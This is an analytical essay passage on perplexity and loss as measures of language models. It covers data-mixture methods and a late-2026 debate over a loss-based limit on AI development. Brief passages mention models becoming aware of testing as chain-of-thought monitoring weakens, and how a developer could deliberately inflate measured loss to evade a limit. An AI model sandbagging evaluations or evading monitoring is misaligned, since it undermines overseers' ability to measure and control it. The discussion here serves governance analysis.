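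These rankings exaggerate the differences in prediction because Yuan and colleagues scored models by the number of bits saved per token, adjusted by a constant and divided by the logarithm of the computation the model needs. A tokenizer with longer tokens saves more bits per token, and token length alone had a correlation above 0.98 with the score. On a mix of text, their score puts GLM-4 9B well ahead of Qwen3 8B, and Qwen3 8B well ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. Converting their figures to bits per byte, where lower is better, puts GLM last at 0.695, behind Llama at 0.687 and Qwen at 0.679.

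The converted figures lie within 0.016 bits per byte of each other, although the models come from three companies. When scores are this close, the simple model implies that modest differences in training data could decide the ranking on any one corpus. None of these studies has tested this directly with current models. Such a test would require about a dozen recent base models of similar size, scored on matching and mismatched corpora and on separate benchmarks for each ability.

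Such a test would also show whether loss is still linked to specific skills now that models receive more training after the base stage. Huang and colleagues measured loss and ability on the same base models. Ivanov compared the loss of base models with the ability of finished ones, but used only an overall index. Reinforcement learning may improve programming and mathematics much more than factual knowledge. If so, loss on code could still predict how well a base model programs but reveal little about the assistant that a company builds from it.

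## Choosing training data by its score on a test corpus

The studies so far used test corpora to grade existing models. Developers also use them to decide what the next model should train on. They train small models on different mixtures of text, then train the large model on the mixture that gave the lowest loss on the test corpus. This makes the choice of corpus matter more, because if the test corpus contains little code, the next model will be trained on little code too.

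### Fitting loss to the training mixture

Nobody can train a model on every possible mixture, so researchers try a few dozen or a few hundred and fit a formula to the results. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained small models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages. The loss on each kind of text followed this formula:

loss on a domain = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + t_M r_M)

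Here r₁ to r_M are the shares of the M domains in the training mixture. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test domain. The loss c does not depend on the mixture, and k scales the part of the loss that does. Each t measures the effect of training on one domain, and a negative t means more of that text lowers the loss. Among five broad kinds of text from the Pile, most had little effect on each other, but training on dialogue helped the model predict internet text, and training on symbolic text made prose harder to predict.

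Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 of the mixtures and tested it on the other eight. Its predictions of log loss were off by 0.04 on average for code and by less than 0.01 for books and web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses gave an error of 0.88 for code, but only 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web pages. The mixture therefore affected the loss on code much more than the loss on books or web pages.

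The loss to minimize is the average over the test corpus, with each domain weighted by its share. A small example shows how the test corpus determines the best mixture. Suppose there are only two kinds of text, encyclopedia and code, each of which helps only with itself, with t = −4 for both. Let s be the encyclopedia's share of the test corpus and r its share of the training mixture. The test loss is then:

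s × (c₁ + k₁ exp(−4r)) + (1 − s) × (c₂ + k₂ exp(−4(1 − r)))

It is lowest when:

r = 1/2 + (1/8) × ln(s k₁ / ((1 − s) k₂))

| Encyclopedia's share of the test corpus | Best share in training, if k₁ = k₂ | Best share in training, if k₂ = 3k₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 67% | 54% |
| 95% | 87% | 73% |

The constants c₁ and c₂ drop out, so the entropy floors don't affect the choice. In the middle column, the best training mixture is more balanced than the test corpus, because the first examples of a domain help more than later ones. In the last column, the loss on code depends three times as strongly on the mixture, so code gets almost half of the training data even when it makes up a fifth of the test corpus.

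Fitting the formula at full size would require training dozens of large models. Ye and colleagues avoided this by extrapolating:

1. Choose 20 mixtures of RedPajama, an open training collection. Train models with 70 million to 410 million weights on each mixture, for 30 billion tokens.
2. For each mixture, extrapolate the loss to 100 billion tokens, and then to a model with a billion weights.
3. Fit the formula to these predicted losses.
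4. Pick the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on the test corpus, which was the Pile's validation set.

They then trained a billion-weight model on the chosen mixture. It needed 73% as many training steps as a model trained on RedPajama's default mixture to reach the same loss on the Pile. By the end of training, its loss was as low as the default model's would have been after an estimated 48% more steps.

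Those gains were measured on the Pile, and other tests were less favorable. *BiMix* (2024), which proposes a competing formula, trained a billion-weight model on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, using Ye and colleagues' shares. The loss fell faster than with the default mixture, but the model did only about as well on tasks as one trained on that mixture. *Chameleon* (2025), another competitor, used the same shares for a model with 684 million weights and compared it with a model trained on its own mixture. The table shows both models' perplexities on SlimPajama.

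| Text | Mixture tuned to the Pile | Chameleon's mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv papers | 7.55 | 8.31 |
| GitHub code | 4.01 | 4.20 |
| Books | 45.06 | 39.23 |
| Common Crawl | 44.21 | 40.11 |
| C4 | 45.79 | 42.59 |

The mixture tuned to the Pile was better for papers and code, and worse for books and web pages. This is as one would expect, since research makes up over a quarter of the Pile's text and code is also well represented.

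### DoReMi and the worst domain

A developer who doesn't want to decide how much each domain should count can try to do reasonably well on all of them. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, minimize the loss on whichever domain is furthest behind. Raw losses would be no use for finding that domain, because the one with the highest entropy floor would usually look worst. They therefore measure how far a model is behind a reference model. (They call this gap "excess loss", but it is not the distance from the entropy floor, which nobody knows.)

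1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size. At each step, compute how much higher its loss is than the reference model's on each domain, counting only tokens on which it does worse.
3. Multiply each domain's weight by exp(gap), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. A gap of 0.3 nats, for example, multiplies a weight by 1.35 before rescaling. Domains with a larger weight then have more influence on the model's training.
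4. Average the weights over the whole run, and use them as the mixture for the large model.

A domain of random digits would get little weight, because both models would do equally badly on it. A very easy domain would get little weight too, because both would soon do well.

Xie and colleagues ran this on the Pile with 280-million-parameter models. The table shows some of the shares before and after. Their starting shares are measured in tokens and differ from the Pile's published shares, which are measured in bytes, especially for Wikipedia (9.2% against 1.5%).

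| Part of the Pile | Default | DoReMi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| arXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

With the new mixture, a model with 8 billion weights scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average on five tasks, and it matched the default mixture's final score after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Its perplexity improved on all 22 domains, including arXiv papers, whose share had fallen by 96%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and hardest domains need few examples, and that more training on the ones in between helps with everything.

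The task result is weaker evidence about the domains that lost the most. The five tasks were four sets of factual questions and LAMBADA, so they would not have revealed a weakness in programming or mathematics. The mixture also depended on the size of the small models. When these had a billion weights instead of 280 million, most of the increase went to OpenWebText2 instead of Pile-CC.

### RegMix and the choice of web pages

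In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ask which loss a developer should minimize. They trained 64 models with a billion weights each on different mixtures of 17 parts of the Pile, and compared the loss on each part with scores on 13 tasks. Although only the mixture varied, accuracy ranged from 18.9% to 33.5% on LAMBADA and from 33.0% to 43.4% on HellaSwag.

They found that the loss on Pile-CC had the strongest correlation with most tasks, and its correlation with HellaSwag was close to 1. They had expected the loss on Wikipedia to track the tasks best, since its text is considered high quality and many tasks are based on it. They think Pile-CC did better because web pages cover so many topics. Of 100 individual websites, more than 85% had a loss that correlated very strongly with the loss on Pile-CC. A site about video games, ign.com, showed nearly the same pattern across tasks as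 the whole collection. This agrees with Thrush and colleagues' finding that it matters little which websites one picks. The 64 models were also the same size, so differences in their loss on Wikipedia may have come largely from how much Wikipedia they had been trained on.

Liu and colleagues therefore chose Pile-CC as their target. They trained 512 tiny models, with a million weights each, on random mixtures, and fitted decision trees to predict the loss on Pile-CC from each mixture's shares. They then averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a billion-weight model on the result. The table compares this model with models trained on data chosen in other ways. The table's averages cover 14 tasks, and its last column gives the number of arithmetic operations used to choose the data.

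| Training data | Average score | HellaSwag | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile's default mixture | 45.1 | 37.4 | none |
| Filtered by perplexity | 46.2 | 43.1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| DoReMi's mixture | 46.8 | 43.4 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8 | 44.1 | none |
| RegMix's mixture | 47.3 | 44.2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Training only on web pages gave 1.7 of the 2.2 points that RegMix gained over the default. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing web pages as the target, and the 512 tiny models added the remaining half point.

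That decision depends on the tasks. All 14 test ordinary language, such as common sense, school science and reading comprehension, and none involves programming. Huang and colleagues found that scores on web pages track knowledge well and mathematics much less well, so a developer who wanted a good programming assistant would probably have picked a different target and ended up with a different mixture. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) makes a related argument that automated methods like RegMix have been validated only on simple general abilities, and that tiny models predict poorly when the goals also include mathematics and code, because they don't train for long enough.

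### The test corpus and the size of the model

Developers use test corpora to choose the size of a model as well as its data. The number of operations needed for training is roughly:

operations = 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

With a fixed amount of compute, a model with more weights has to train on fewer tokens. To find the best balance, developers train models of several sizes with the same compute and look for the lowest loss on a test corpus. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best balance depends on what developers measure.

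Roberts and colleagues used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and models with 40 million to 8 billion weights. About 58% of the training data was rich in facts and 20% contained code. They measured the loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions and programming problems. The knowledge questions came from TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions, MMLU and SQuAD. SQuAD is a reading test, but they removed the passages so that a model had to know the answers. The programming problems included HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench. They formed their hypotheses on one group of these sets and checked them on another. As a baseline, they used the balance that Meta had calculated for Llama 3 from its own test corpus.

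Compared with that baseline, knowledge questions favored more weights and code favored more training data. This was true of every set in both groups. (They left SWE-bench out of the averages because at small budgets it favored data so strongly that the best size fell outside the range they had tried.)

The difference could have come from the mixture, which had almost three times as much factual text as code. So at the smallest budget, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. A larger share of either kind raised the best model size for the corresponding skill. But when the share of factual text in one mixture equaled the share of code in another, knowledge still needed more weights than code did. They suspect this is because facts are harder to compress than code and have to be memorized one by one.

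They then replaced the questions with three ordinary test corpora: FineWeb (web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and The Stack (code). The best number of weights differed by more than 30% between these corpora at the smallest budget, and by more than 10% at each of the three largest. It was higher for the two web corpora. For example, if the best model for The Stack at the smallest budget had 200 million weights and was trained on 5 billion tokens, a model with 30% more weights would have 260 million and be trained on about 3.8 billion tokens.

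Roberts and colleagues also report a difference of almost 50% in experiments that changed the training mixture. They describe it in their introduction as the variation in the best size for a single skill across mixtures, but in their detailed results as the largest gap between test corpora on some of those mixtures. The figure applies only to the smallest budget and is separate from the 30% for the standard mixture.

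None of the three corpora represented both knowledge and code. As the share of code in training rose, the loss steadily rose on both web corpora and fell on The Stack. A test corpus that combined web text and code would probably have favored an intermediate share. The best model sizes for knowledge and code coincided when the training data contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text, but the loss on FineWeb would be lower with less code than that, and the loss on The Stack would be lower with more.

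Choosing the wrong model size may matter little for large models. Roberts and colleagues note that, according to Meta, the curve of loss against model size flattens as the compute budget grows, so being 10% off the best size changes the loss very little. Roberts and colleagues also used code to represent reasoning in general, and their results may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

### Filtering documents by perplexity

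Perplexity can also select individual documents. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, did this with a small model:

1. Train a model with 125 million weights on a random part of the training collection.
2. Use it to compute the perplexity of every document in the rest.
3. Keep half of the documents and train a much larger model on them.

Which half to keep depends on the collection. For the Pile, Ankner and colleagues got the best results by keeping the documents with the highest perplexity, which the small model predicted worst. For Dolma, most of which comes from web pages, keeping the middle half worked best. The table shows their results for models with a billion weights. They averaged scores over 33 tasks in five categories, including symbolic problem solving, and adjusted them so that random guessing gets zero.

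| Training data | Task score | Symbolic problem solving | Perplexity on unfiltered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile, unfiltered | 13.7 | 3.5 | 7.83 |
| The Pile, highest half | 15.6 | 3.4 | 8.51 |
| Dolma, unfiltered | 13.8 | 3.6 | 13.53 |
| Dolma, middle half | 15.4 | 3.4 | 14.33 |

Filtering improved the average task score but raised the models' perplexity on text from the original collection, by 9% for the Pile and 6% for Dolma. Anyone who chose between the datasets by perplexity on a test split would have kept the unfiltered one and got a model worse at the tasks.

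The reason is probably what the filter removed. On the Pile, the shares of the two web collections nearly doubled, while the shares of GitHub, arXiv and PubMed Central fell by two-thirds or more. Code takes few bits to encode, so a rule that keeps the documents that are hardest to predict discards much of it. The test split still contained the usual amounts of code and papers, but the filtered model had trained on a smaller share of both. Ankner and colleagues say the original collection is unlikely to be a fair test of a model trained on a filtered version.

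But the task results also depend on which abilities are tested. For models with 3 billion weights trained on the Pile, filtering raised the average score from 18.6 to 20.7 but lowered symbolic problem solving from 4.9 to 2.9. On Dolma, the average rose from 19.2 to 19.8, while symbolic problem solving fell from 4.4 to 3.3. The higher perplexity on the original text may therefore have reflected a real loss of ability that the task average didn't show.

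### Benchmark answers as the test corpus

If loss on general text can point to the wrong data, developers can instead measure loss on the answers to the questions they care about, using a benchmark's answer key as the test corpus. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for choosing data in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 training corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion weights, with three runs for each combination of corpus and size. They then checked whether small models could predict which of two corpora would produce the better billion-weight model.

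Comparing task scores at a single small size, such as 150 million weights, gave the right answer for about 80% of the pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. Some tasks were much harder to predict than others. Small models predicted results well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but hardly any small experiment could predict results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

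The biggest gain came from replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, averaged per character, which is closely related to bits per byte on the answers. With this measure, predictions for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, MBPP and HumanEval were more than 80% accurate using 0.01% of the computation needed for the billion-weight models. For half of the ten multiple-choice tasks, the plain probability worked better at small sizes than measures that also took the wrong answers into account. The plain probability also depends on the format of the answer, but all these models had the same design and tokenizer, which removes one source of irrelevant differences.

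*Signal and Noise* found that bits per byte on correct answers separates models more clearly than the usual scores, and it shows why this helps. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved copies, each divided by the mean score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the accuracy of decisions based on small models. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this accuracy well. Switching to bits per byte improved these decisions on 90% of the benchmarks, and on 73% it reduced the error in predicting a larger model's score.

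The drawback is that an answer key is a narrow target. A mixture can lower the loss on written solutions to word problems by including more text with the same layout and phrasing, without making a model better at arithmetic. Xie and colleagues warn that tuning a mixture on a set of tasks risks overfitting to those tasks. *DataDecide* doesn't rule this out, because its 25 corpora were existing collections and variations on them, and nobody had tuned them to make the answers more probable. The probability of an answer may be a good guide among such corpora but a worse one among mixtures optimized for it.

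A broad test set reduces this risk. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes one that the Allen Institute used while training OLMo 3, with 18,523 documents from sources including books, Reddit, research papers, code, Wikipedia and several web collections. A training mixture does well on it only if it helps with many kinds of text. But somebody still had to decide how many documents to take from each source, and web pages come from at least three collections: C4, Dolma's selection from Common Crawl, and the Pile.

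### From small models to large ones

All of these methods assume that a mixture good for a small model is also good for a large one. Liu and colleagues found strong support for this when they used models with a million weights to predict the ranking of 64 models a thousand times larger. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. However, they ranked the models by their loss on web pages, and the mixtures were random and often extreme, with some domains absent and others dominant. Such mixtures are much easier to rank than the similar ones a developer would choose between at the end of a search.

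*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best training mixture changes with model size. Larger models did best with a higher share of factual text and lower shares of mathematics and code. This fits Roberts and colleagues' result that knowledge benefits most from extra parameters. A developer who uses a small model's best mixture to train a larger one may therefore include too little factual text, even if the test corpus is exactly right.

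The formulas can also be inaccurate. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing methods all minimize an average loss but assume different relations between that loss and the mixture. The methods often set the constants in these relations inaccurately, which explains their inconsistent results. *Aioli* instead estimates the constants and adjusts the mixture throughout training.

Some newer work also changes the mixture during training. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) predicts a good mixture for each stage from the small models' losses throughout training, whereas RegMix used only their final losses. On the Pile, a billion-parameter model trained this way beat both RegMix and DoReMi over 13 tasks. It still beat RegMix when RegMix-D used only 128 small models, a quarter as many as RegMix. *FastMix* (2026) cuts search time from hundreds of GPU-hours to about one.

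*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to explain why such formulas work. It assumes that all domains draw on the same basic skills but also need specialized ones, which compete for a model's limited capacity. Its formula chose mixtures with lower test perplexity than those from Ye and colleagues' formula, RegMix and BiMix in all four settings tested. But it again minimizes a weighted sum of losses on the domains, and the weights are an input. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats the procedure as a standard problem in experimental statistics, in which one varies the proportions of ingredients and measures a response. The response can be the loss on any corpus or the score on any task, and the statistical method is the same for either.

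## One company's code as a measure of general progress

In late 2026, the choice of test corpus became part of a debate about how fast companies should develop AI. On November 22, Pachocki published the log loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this score. On December 4, Kaplan replied with a loss curve for Anthropic's models and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

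### The two curves

OpenAI has tracked its models' perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5 it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main losses and the abilities Pachocki links to them.

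| Model | Log loss | Abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| current models | below 0.80 | large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| a more recent model | about 0.76 | solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | unknown, but he expects them to change the field |

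Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76. A loss of 0.69, in the middle of the last range, corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

Most of the recent decline in loss happened within a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the research group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

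Pachocki prefers perplexity to task benchmarks because models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, while perplexity has remained the same measure for years and, in his view, has reliably indicated new abilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal at length. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. As loss falls, Pachocki expects such checks to work less well and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

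The mathematics results are his main reason for urgency. After OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring can speed up as much.

Kaplan agrees that AI systems must not improve themselves without human oversight. He also calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's loss also falls over time. But he objects to using loss as the basis for a limit.

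Treating OpenAI's curve as a measure of general progress, and then building a shared limit on it, requires four premises:

1. The test has stayed the same, so only changes in the models affect the score.
2. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better also predicts other text better.
3. A model that predicts text better can do more.
4. Companies can compare their scores.

According to KIberblick, Pachocki acknowledges that companies' numbers are not directly comparable, that perplexity doesn't measure what a model can do in practice or reflect improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

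### The same test for every model

Private code has a clear advantage over Wikipedia or public GitHub projects because copies are rare on the web and its owner can keep it out of the training data. The test files also stay the same, so a change in the score can't come from harder or easier text.

A fixed text still becomes more familiar to newer models. If the files date from GPT-3.5's era, some of them probably use software libraries that were new then. GPT-3.5's training data would have included little about those libraries, while a model trained in 2026 would have years of documentation and public code that uses them in its training data. Its loss would be lower even if it had not been trained on the files and were no better at programming. This effect should be gradual, so it probably doesn't explain a sudden change in 2026.

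The length of a token may also have changed between models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a new tokenizer, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If tokens in this code became 5% longer, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 per new token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement, although the two models look nearly equal on the chart. The new tokenizer can't explain a drop in 2026, however, because OpenAI had already introduced it in 2024.

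OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible. Every model predicts the same files, so differences between samples don't add noise to the comparison, but a few files could have a large effect. A model with a loss of 0.88 on unfamiliar files and 0.05 on memorized ones would have an overall loss of 0.78 if it had memorized 12% of the test set. That drop is about as large as most of the recent decline.

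There is no evidence that this happened, and OpenAI keeps the test files out of training. But programmers copy code, so the company's other repositories could contain near-copies of them, which would matter if OpenAI trained on those repositories. OpenAI could check by plotting the curve for each file or project separately. If the acceleration appears in nearly all of them, a few leaked files can't be the cause.

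### Ord's objection about code

Ord's other objection, as Ivanov describes it, is that recent models are trained with more focus on code, so the drop in their loss on code may overstate their general progress.

This is plausible. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include in the training mixture as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. The effect could also be large. Extra training on code let CodeLlama compress new code into 22% fewer bytes than Llama 2, though it got worse at compressing other kinds of text. That reduction is about the same as the whole decline in OpenAI's curve, which fell 23%, from 0.99 to 0.76. OpenAI's models presumably trained on plenty of code from the start, so adding more would help them less than it helped Llama 2. Still, a drop of this size on code alone doesn't prove that a model has improved at anything else.

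In Ivanov's study of 19 open models, code, web pages and miscellaneous text gave nearly the same estimate of how much more capable newer models are than older ones at the same loss. If the newer models had mainly gained familiarity with code, they would be less capable than one would expect from their loss on code, and the estimated gain would be smaller for code than for web pages. Because the estimates differed little, Ivanov concludes that using code as the test text doesn't matter much.

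This is good evidence about the open models as a group, but weaker about OpenAI. Companies choose their own training mixtures, and OpenAI may have increased its share of code by more than the others did. OpenAI's test is also a single dataset, and single datasets agreed less well in Ivanov's study than his mixes did. OpenAI could settle this by scoring the same 13 models on fixed collections of novels, research papers and web pages. If the loss on those has also fallen about seven times faster since February, extra code is not the explanation.

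The acceleration may also have a cause unrelated to the corpus. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the recent rate is temporary. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help test this explanation. If the new models lie on the same line as the old ones, bigger training runs explain the drop, but if they lie below it, better methods or different data must have contributed.

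Over the whole period since GPT-3.5, models that got better at predicting code probably also got better at predicting other text. The first and last models differ so much that almost any corpus would rank them correctly. But a limit has to separate models just below it from models just above it, and these differ only slightly. In Huang and colleagues' data, scores on web pages and Python were much less closely related among models of similar size than among all the general models.

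Perplexity on OpenAI's code may be better suited as a warning sign for one particular risk, the automation of AI research, which worries both Pachocki and Kaplan. An AI company's code presumably includes many programs for training and testing models, so predicting it well should be more closely related to automating AI research than predicting novels would be. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a benchmark for general intelligence, which is a much broader claim.

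### Ability at equal loss

Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The table shows the figures from Kaplan's post as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The losses for the OpenAI models are on OpenAI's code.

| Model | Log loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
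| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long stage of reasoning. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and scores 10 points higher, as the third premise would predict. However, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher.

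Someone who tracks only loss can also miss most of a company's progress over several years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little difference in loss. It attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was larger.

Pachocki accepts that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. He and Kaplan disagree more about what a limit should be based on. Kaplan expects companies to respond to a cap on pretraining by scaling up reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

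A cap on perplexity could be useful even if it only slows progress. Ivanov estimates that it could at most halve the speed of progress if the trend in open models holds elsewhere. He isn't sure that it does, especially if a cap means companies can improve their models only through later training and more computation per answer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which companies train no models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules.

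Choosing a particular limit, such as 0.70, needs stronger evidence than the general trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. His table matches abilities to losses after the fact, for one company's models, whose size, training data and later training also changed. Veličković and colleagues showed that loss can also improve because a model has become more confident, even if no more of its predictions are right.

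The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, so differences in loss are hard to interpret. If that floor is 0.60 nats per token, GPT-3.5's loss was 0.39 above it and the model at 0.76 is 0.16 above it, so reaching 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining excess. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement would remove only 13%. For the same reason, a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that abilities improve seven times as fast.

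### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so the heights of their curves can't be compared. The choice of files can greatly affect the loss. In earlier research, Luo and colleagues' model with 2.3 billion weights had a log loss of 0.254 on private code from a different company. This was a third of the loss of the OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems, but nobody would conclude that the smaller model is more capable.

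Differences in tokenization are another obstacle to comparing companies' models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.76 per token, and another company's model predicts the same files equally well but splits them into 20% more tokens. The second model's loss would be 0.63 per token, so it would appear to have passed Pachocki's entire range of 0.68 to 0.70. Measuring bits per byte would solve this problem, but only if both companies used the same files.

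According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks the slopes of the curves can be compared even though their heights can't. That is only roughly true. If Anthropic's code contains more standard text that every model already predicts well, an improvement that lowers loss by 0.04 on OpenAI's code might lower it by only 0.02 on Anthropic's, and Anthropic would appear to be progressing half as fast. Comparing each curve with its own past is safer. If every improvement lowers loss half as much on one company's code, its old and new slopes both shrink by half, so a sevenfold acceleration is still sevenfold.

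Kaplan also warns that a company's training setup, or how it formats the test text, can change the score. Pachocki's range is only 0.02 wide, so small choices matter. In the Parameter Golf contest, giving a model more context for each prediction lowered its score by 0.032 bits per byte without changing the model. At 2.4 bytes per token, that is about 0.05 nats per token. Anyone setting a shared limit would therefore have to specify the context window, the order of the files and whether the model sees their names.

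### Making a model look worse

Compression contests have to prevent artificially good scores, such as those of programs that contain the test text. A limit on development based on loss reverses the incentive, because a company that wants to continue development would benefit from an artificially high loss.

Larsen et al. and Ivanov both use the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. A company could raise its model's measured loss in a similar way, but by a smaller amount. Suppose the model's real loss is 0.66 and the limit is 0.70. If the company makes the model give 3,000 times less probability to tokens containing a Z, the loss on each of those tokens rises by about 8 nats. If they make up 0.5% of the test, the overall loss rises by 0.04,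 to 0.70. The company could later train the model to use the letter normally.

An inspector would notice a missing letter, but a company could use less obvious methods. It could leave most code out of pretraining, measure the loss, and add the code in a later stage. The C4 model's failure on arXiv papers in Paloma suggests how large the effect could be. The rules would also have to define where pretraining ends, or a company could report the loss of an early copy and continue training.

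### Designs for a shared corpus

Models would be much easier to compare if companies scored them on the same text, in bits per byte. The companies would still have to decide who holds the text, whether it changes, and how many kinds of text to include. Each choice would affect what the scores reward and how companies could cheat.

| Corpus | What it rewards | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
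| Private, held by one company | familiarity with that company's languages and habits | outsiders can't check the score, and the company could pick convenient files |
| Private, held by an outside body | prediction of text that no model has memorized | the text stops being secret once a company has seen it |
| Public | prediction, but also memorization | a company could train on the text, or avoid similar text to raise its loss |
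| Fixed | progress on one scale over many years | leaks accumulate, and the text becomes familiar |
| Refreshed | knowledge of recent events and tools | harder or easier text looks like a change in the models |
| One domain | ability in that domain and familiarity with it | a company could change its loss by adjusting one part of the training mixture |
| Many domains | breadth | companies could dispute the weights, or spoil one domain to raise the average |

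The simplest first step would be for two companies to score their models on each other's held-out code. Suppose they got these results in bits per byte (the figures are invented):

| Model | Company P's code | Company Q's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P's model | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Q's model | 0.56 | 0.57 |

P's model leads by 0.06 on P's code and trails by 0.04 on Q's. If both models benefit equally from familiarity with their own company's code, that benefit is 0.05, and P's model is ahead by 0.01 without it. Neither company could have separated this lead from the familiarity benefit using only its own code. But few companies would want to show their code to a competitor, so an outside body would probably have to run the test.

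To score a model itself, that body would need the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. If it gave the company the text instead, the text would no longer be secret. The evaluators inside companies that Kaplan's post describes could get around this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, then bringing in the text and scoring exactly that model. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks of this kind.

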